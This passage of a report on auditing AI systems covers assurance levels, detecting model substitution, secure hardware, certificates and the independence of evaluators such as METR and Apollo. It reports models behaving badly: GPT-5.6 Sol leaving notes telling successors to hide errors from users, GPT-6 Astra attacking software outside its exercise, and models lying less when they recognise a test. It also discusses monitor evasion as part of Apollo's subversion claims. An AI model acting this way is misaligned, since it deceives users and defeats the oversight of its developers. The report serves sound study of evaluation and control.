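| Serious violations are just as rare in customers' everyday use | AAL-2 | The auditor needs incident records and monitoring results |
| A stop command halts the agent within five seconds | AAL-1 | The auditor can time it on a test account |
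| The developer can restore an earlier version within a day | AAL-2 | The auditor needs records of previous restorations, or a rehearsal |
| No copy of a withdrawn model is still running | AAL-3 | The auditor must account for the company's use of computers |
| The model lies in fewer than 5% of a stated set of cases | AAL-1 | The auditor can compare its statements with its answers to neutral questions |
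| The model would lie as rarely if it did not recognise the test | AAL-2 | The auditor needs to examine or alter the model's internals |

AAL-1 is generally enough to check a claim about what happened in a specified test. The auditor needs AAL-2 when a claim depends on the developer's records or on why the model behaved as it did. Even with AAL-2, the last claim in the table would be hard to establish, because suppressing a model's recognition of tests also changes the model in other ways.

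A developer's customers can check the simplest claims themselves. The bank, for example, can count the words in its letters without a $300,000 audit. To check its own agent, the bank can also use records that an outside auditor of the developer would lack, including the payment ledger and the complaints that its customers actually sent.

### Cost, leaks and false reassurance

The bank was willing to lose €1,000 a day to wrong refunds, or €365,000 a year. An AAL-1 audit of the underlying model would cost a comparable amount, so the bank would have little reason to commission one alone. The developer might have more reason to, because all its customers could use the result. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that shared audits save businesses from each investigating the same model. They call their cost estimates very uncertain and expect automation to lower costs, though auditors may spend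 the savings on more thorough testing. They also want most developers to take part, so that careful companies don't bear a cost their competitors avoid.

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or model weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model. They concede that such access is hard to design, because an auditor could sometimes reconstruct weights from apparently harmless measurements. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. They add that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer,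 but so far only with small models not in commercial use.

Audits can also reassure people too much. Once companies know the criteria, they may work towards passing the audit instead of making the product safer. Brundage and colleagues reply that every report should state its level, scope and assumptions, and should lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. They also propose an oversight body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body would need new laws. These measures would help a bank that reads the report more than a customer who sees only the words "independently audited" in an advertisement.

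The most serious weakness is that the two highest levels do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. An auditor at those levels must be confident that nothing important is missing, but an employee could disable a safety feature in moments or carry the weights out on a USB stick. They recommend trial audits and research into tools such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data but are still too slow for large-scale use. For now, anyone relying on an audit has to assume that the company did not try to deceive the auditor.

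### Checking which model answers

Even a thorough audit is of little use to the bank if the provider serves a different model from the one the auditor tested. If the bank downloads the model, it can confirm that the file is the one the auditor tested by comparing checksums, also called *hashes*. A provider can publish the hash of a hosted model too, but the bank can't see which file produced the answer it received, so it has to look for evidence in the answers.

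Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, then compares the replies position by position. The *similarity* of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. The auditor averages these similarities and calculates

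difference = similarity within the trusted group + similarity within the provider's group − 2 × similarity between the groups

Suppose replies from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 14. The difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sources were the same model, the difference would be close to zero. To judge whether 12 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the groups and checks how often a difference at least that large appears.

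With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave a different distribution of replies from the published weights. If all 31 had used those weights, a false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced only one or two failures on average. However, the test can't distinguish fraud from a technical choice, and all 11 endpoints may have been running modified versions of the right model.

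That difficulty is greater when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate such substitution from honest differences in settings:

1. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's replies would be if that model had written it.
2. The auditor finds the temperature that brings the average surprise score for the whole batch closest to zero. This allows for settings that affect every reply.
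3. The auditor counts the replies that are still extremely surprising, and compares the number with the most that honest settings would normally produce.

The test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of 200 replies with another model's, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The researchers also calibrated an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test to allow for differences between honest endpoints, and that version never detected the substitution. The company was comparing its own method with competing ones, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

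The test almost always missed one substitute, an older version of the advertised model, when the replies came from the developer's own platform. Under ordinary user settings, it never detected the older version there, but it did so 69% of the time when one provider served it. Replacing a quarter of the replies raised detection on the developer's platform to only 7%. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, although an auditor with white-box access could.

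A bank that uses a closed model can at least check whether the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts to which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can reverse their order. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. Later they send these prompts again and compare the answers. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried, and in controlled tests the method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest black-box method. It could help reveal faults like those that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks.

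*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of further training from the probabilities a model assigns to words. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace supplied these probabilities. The method does not identify the cause of a change or show that the provider was serving the right model to begin with.

The risk of substitution depends heavily on the seller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven failed an identity check based on characteristic patterns in their answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model's patterns supports a suspicion of substitution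 but doesn't prove it. The study didn't investigate whether official sellers substitute models, but its results are a good reason for the bank to buy from an official seller.

A dishonest provider can also try to avoid detection. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that Cai and colleagues tested output-based methods against such providers and concluded that software alone cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions.

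### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, and produce a signed record of what they loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for public agencies that use AI to assess applications. The processor hashes the software, the model's weights, the prompt and the security settings, then signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. It adds the time and a one-time number so that nobody can pass off an old record as new. An outside verifier can then compare the record with a public list of approved versions without needing to see the weights.

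*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the audit inside such hardware and publishing the signed result, so customers can later verify that they are using the model that passed. A prototype ran standard tests on Llama-3.1, which shows the idea can work but not that a provider could afford it for a frontier model with millions of users.

This is stronger evidence of identity than a comparison of answers, if the hardware is sound and the manufacturer is honest. It gives no evidence that the approved model behaves well. It also covers only what runs in the protected area, so the bank would have to separately check a payment tool that runs on its own servers.

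### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and audit guidelines

Vendors often offer a certificate as evidence of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certified company must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, monitor its performance, conduct internal audits and correct problems. An independent certification body checks that it does, usually with a full audit every three years and a smaller one each year in between.

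The certificate therefore attests that the company has a process for managing AI and follows it, but not that a model is accurate, honest or easy to stop, because the standard sets no pass mark for any of these. A vendor could hold a certificate while its refund agent made mistakes in 5% of cases, if the vendor had assessed and accepted that risk and kept proper records. The bank should also check the certificate's scope, which may cover only some of the company's products or activities.

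A certificate is still evidence of how the vendor is likely to respond when something goes wrong. A company that records incidents and assigns someone to fix them is more likely to notice that an update has doubled the rate of wrong refunds. The bank can ask to see how the vendor handled its last such problem.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) give more detailed instructions for auditing a developer. They list an ISO/IEC 42001 report as one of the documents to collect, and instruct the auditor to confirm that the company's outside audits covered the places where it trains and runs its models. Many of the other checks also concern policies and records. For example, the auditor checks whether managers have approved a security policy and reviewed it within the past year.

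Some of the checks examine the product more directly. The auditor compares the company's list of models with its training logs, which could expose a model the company left off the list and so reduce portfolio blindness. For a sample of models, the auditor looks for evidence that the company tested each one for resistance to attacks, privacy and bias before release. The guidelines also require the company to sign its model files, validate them before deployment, and document changes between versions.

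An auditor who follows these instructions can establish that the developer tested for prompt injection and acted on the findings. To learn how often attacks succeeded, the bank needs the test results, the model version, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on.

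## How independent are today's outside evaluations?

An auditor can have all the access it needs and still produce a report that flatters the developer. Suppose the refund agent's vendor wants an outside report for its brochure. It could pick the most lenient of three firms, hint at more work next year, limit the test to easy complaints, and withhold the report if it turns out badly. The bank can look for each of these with four questions:

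- Who chose the evaluator?
- Who pays it?
- Who decides what it tests, and how?
- Who decides what it publishes?

The last question matters most to a reader. A vendor that can veto publication can block unfavourable reports, so a favourable one is weak evidence. A poor answer to one question can be tolerable if the others are good. For example, listed companies pay their own financial auditors, but professional rules govern the auditors' methods, and the company has to publish their opinion. AI evaluators have few such rules, so their independence depends mostly on what they can negotiate.

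### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

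On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that declined to stand behind its own time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (how the networks are designed). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when an assessment needs them.

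METR is at the top of a scheme with three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier, and Anthropic can block publication of reports by evaluators in this tier. Anthropic says this helps build a working relationship with new partners, and it may later expand SecureBio's rights. A bank that reads about an "independent evaluation" of a Claude model therefore has reason to ask which tier the evaluator was in.

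Anthropic has given up its veto in its arrangement with METR, but it can still require redactions in certain categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling these categories narrow and predefined. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact something merely because it is embarrassing.

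Payment is also less of a problem than in most audits. Anthropic's conditions bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access and *tokens*, the units in which they meter use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. METR takes no fee, but it could not do these evaluations if companies stopped inviting it, so it is not fully independent of them operationally. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so.

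Faculty, which will also test Anthropic's models, has a more obvious commercial tie. Its owner, the consultancy Accenture, has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A buyer should know about this when reading Faculty's findings, though it doesn't mean they will be wrong.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that those examiners work in larger teams and have decades of practice. His objection is a good reason not to assume that a subject is free of problems just because the team doesn't mention it.

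### What METR found in November

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. They came from a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement, but they give an early indication of how independent such work can be. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for much of the increase.

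One of the reports, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), directly contradicts the company. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. It also judges that Anthropic's public report understated how much development was speeding up. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in avoiding criticism. The criticism appeared anyway, which is better evidence of METR's independence than any contract clause.

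Readers are much less able to check whether METR was right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who could see it might have reached a different conclusion.

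### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI first tried such an arrangement in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR later obtained much stronger publication rights from Anthropic.

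In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their roles:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
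- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, to help find faults and improve alignment.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

These roles differ in how much independence they need. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, including which behaviour to look for and how. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz likens this to contract work, and he mentions a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but a firm that helps fix a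 training run is poorly placed to certify the resulting model.

Mowshowitz approves of the choice of evaluators but thinks their access falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The critics are right so far that the access falls short of the promise, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary access.

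### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is a good example of how to split a broad assurance into parts that someone can check. "Our models do not secretly work against us" is too vague to test. Apollo will instead assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model's covert efforts to defeat its developer's intentions or controls. The first column below paraphrases the claims, and the others suggest what could support or refute each:

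| Claim | Relevant evidence | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Records of training runs, with the models' reasoning and rewards | Runs that scored higher when the model hid an error |
| Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out | Apollo's own tests on finished and partly trained models | A model that disables a monitor during a test |
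| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Logs and flagged behaviour | One confirmed attempt |
| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it | The monitoring systems, tried on known examples | Examples that the monitors miss |

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose Apollo finds no attempt in 100,000 internal sessions. If the monitors catch every attempt, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, by the same rule as for the bank's clean trials. If they catch only one attempt in a hundred, the rate could be as high as 300 in 100,000. So a report that supported the third claim but left the fourth unsettled would be much less reassuring than it seemed.

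The second claim means little until Apollo and OpenAI define "strong", as with any claim about resisting attackers. It also matters which models Apollo tests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had previously found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes advising its successors to hide errors from users. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so a clean result for one model would not cover another that had behaved as Sol did.

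Six people from Apollo will spend four months on the work and publish two reports, which will include the questions they could not answer. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI may also withhold material for technical or security reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

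The rules about talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who wasn't selected approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

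Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and without that, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do real damage. But it works worst for information that nobody wrote down, which is what evaluators most need from interviews. Von Arx values talking to employees because they "help you find your blind spots", but an engineer may not mention the gap if management has to be told about the conversation.

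### The dismissed researchers

That worry has some basis, because OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff shortly before. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its outside review. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information in violation of clear policies. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security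 staff asked to see their phones and found that some had set their messages with the researcher to disappear. OpenAI says it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns.

The three dispute this. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling, and in a joint letter they deny leaking to the press or acting improperly with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, although the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

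Outsiders can't settle this on the published evidence, and the accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break a rule about confidential information while doing work the company asked for, especially if the rules for talking to evaluators are unclear. The letter also raised the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept METR. The restricted access announced in November fits the second fear, but does not prove that the dismissals were connected to it.

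Whatever the reason, the episode may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. More than 200 researchers had already signed a letter in September setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluation, including protection from retaliation. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company and its employees, because either could use it to show whether a disclosure was allowed.

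### Secrecy and evidence

Developers have serious reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some details of its safety work could help malicious people and that others are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, also defended the redactions in METR's November report by arguing that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster, and so increase the risk that METR worried about. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors included having staff watch them work and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

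The case against secrecy is strongest where experts disagree about what the evidence means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether people could lose control of AI is still too young for ordinary audits. Companies seldom make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. An evaluator's conclusion is therefore a judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to challenge it and develop better methods. By contrast, an accountant can certify a company's cash balance without publishing every bank statement because accountants agree on how to count cash.

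The disagreement is narrower for ordinary product claims. The bank can judge a rate of wrong refunds without seeing the model's architecture if it has the definition of a wrong refund, the number of trials and the configuration. These three details wouldn't help a competitor much, so a vendor that withholds them as trade secrets has a weak excuse. For evidence that really is dangerous to publish, a second evaluator could read the unredacted file and state whether it agrees with the first. That would not satisfy everyone, but it would be better than relying on one team.

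Evaluators can also hold back without any formal redaction. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face hack. It took six days over three visits, and they received the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Better contract terms won't remove this pressure as long as evaluators need an invitation.

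### Governments and uninvited researchers

Government institutes do not need a developer's money or approval to exist. The UK AI Security Institute designs its own tests and has published results unflattering to OpenAI, such as how often GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its exercise. But the institute still depends on developers' cooperation. To test models without their cyber filters, it needed access that ordinary customers do not have, and a developer could refuse that access in the future.

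The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also gets early access to American developers' models through voluntary agreements. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's consent because anyone can download the models' weights. CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The US Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority in AI. An evaluator that is independent of a company can still serve a government with an interest in the result, though that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

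Researchers who have no agreement with the company they are testing are the most independent. Those who tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models, and those who bought access from unofficial resellers, chose their own targets, tested the same product that customers get, and published what they found. However, they could not read logs, interview staff or test unreleased models, and a company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use. In 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing from such bans and from lawsuits.

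Applying the four questions gives a different answer for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets scope and method | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | METR, apart from excluded material | METR, with redactions it can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Agreed claims; Apollo runs its own tests | Apollo, with redactions and limits on staff statements |
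| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access it gets | The institute |
| Uninvited researchers | The researchers | Their employers or funders | The researchers, using public access | The researchers |

The arrangements at the bottom are more independent but usually let evaluators see less than those at the top. METR's terms have improved within a year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. In October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. Apollo's rules at OpenAI fall well short of that.

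Courts can sometimes get evidence that invited evaluators would not see. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, showed a loss of control. The state can ask a judge to order the company to produce documents, which an invited evaluator such as METR cannot do.

### What the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient or it suspects a large-scale risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations it can require access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

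When the Commission has a model evaluated, the developer doesn't choose the evaluator or the scope of the test. But confidentiality rules cover what the Commission learns, so a bank may never see the findings.

American law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model, but doesn't require them to use any. Legislators in Illinois, with SB 315, and in California, with two bills introduced in 2025, have also taken up audits directly. As introduced, California's SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could cite the certificate in its defence. Developers would have a reason to seek out the most lenient body, so the scheme would depend on how strictly the state supervised these bodies.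 The other California bill, AB 1405, would as introduced create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

The main federal commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee the findings. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the Accord, and they may well be enough to satisfy the Accord's wording.

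Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore comply with either a thorough investigation or a brief review by a firm that helped design the safeguards. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent checks on the assessors' work.

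Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain customers if her proposals became standard. This is a reason to be cautious about the proposals, particularly accreditation, which could favour established firms over small research groups such as METR. Her criticism of the Accord should still be taken seriously, because anyone can check whether the one-page text defines "independent", and Reuters, which sells no audits, also reported that the Accord does not say how reviews should work.

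Desai points to a new service, closer to what a bank buys, from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the certification company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The bank should still ask the four questions about it, and a fifth about timing. If the vendor replaces the model a week after a test, the refund agent could run for almost three months under a certificate based on tests of the old model.
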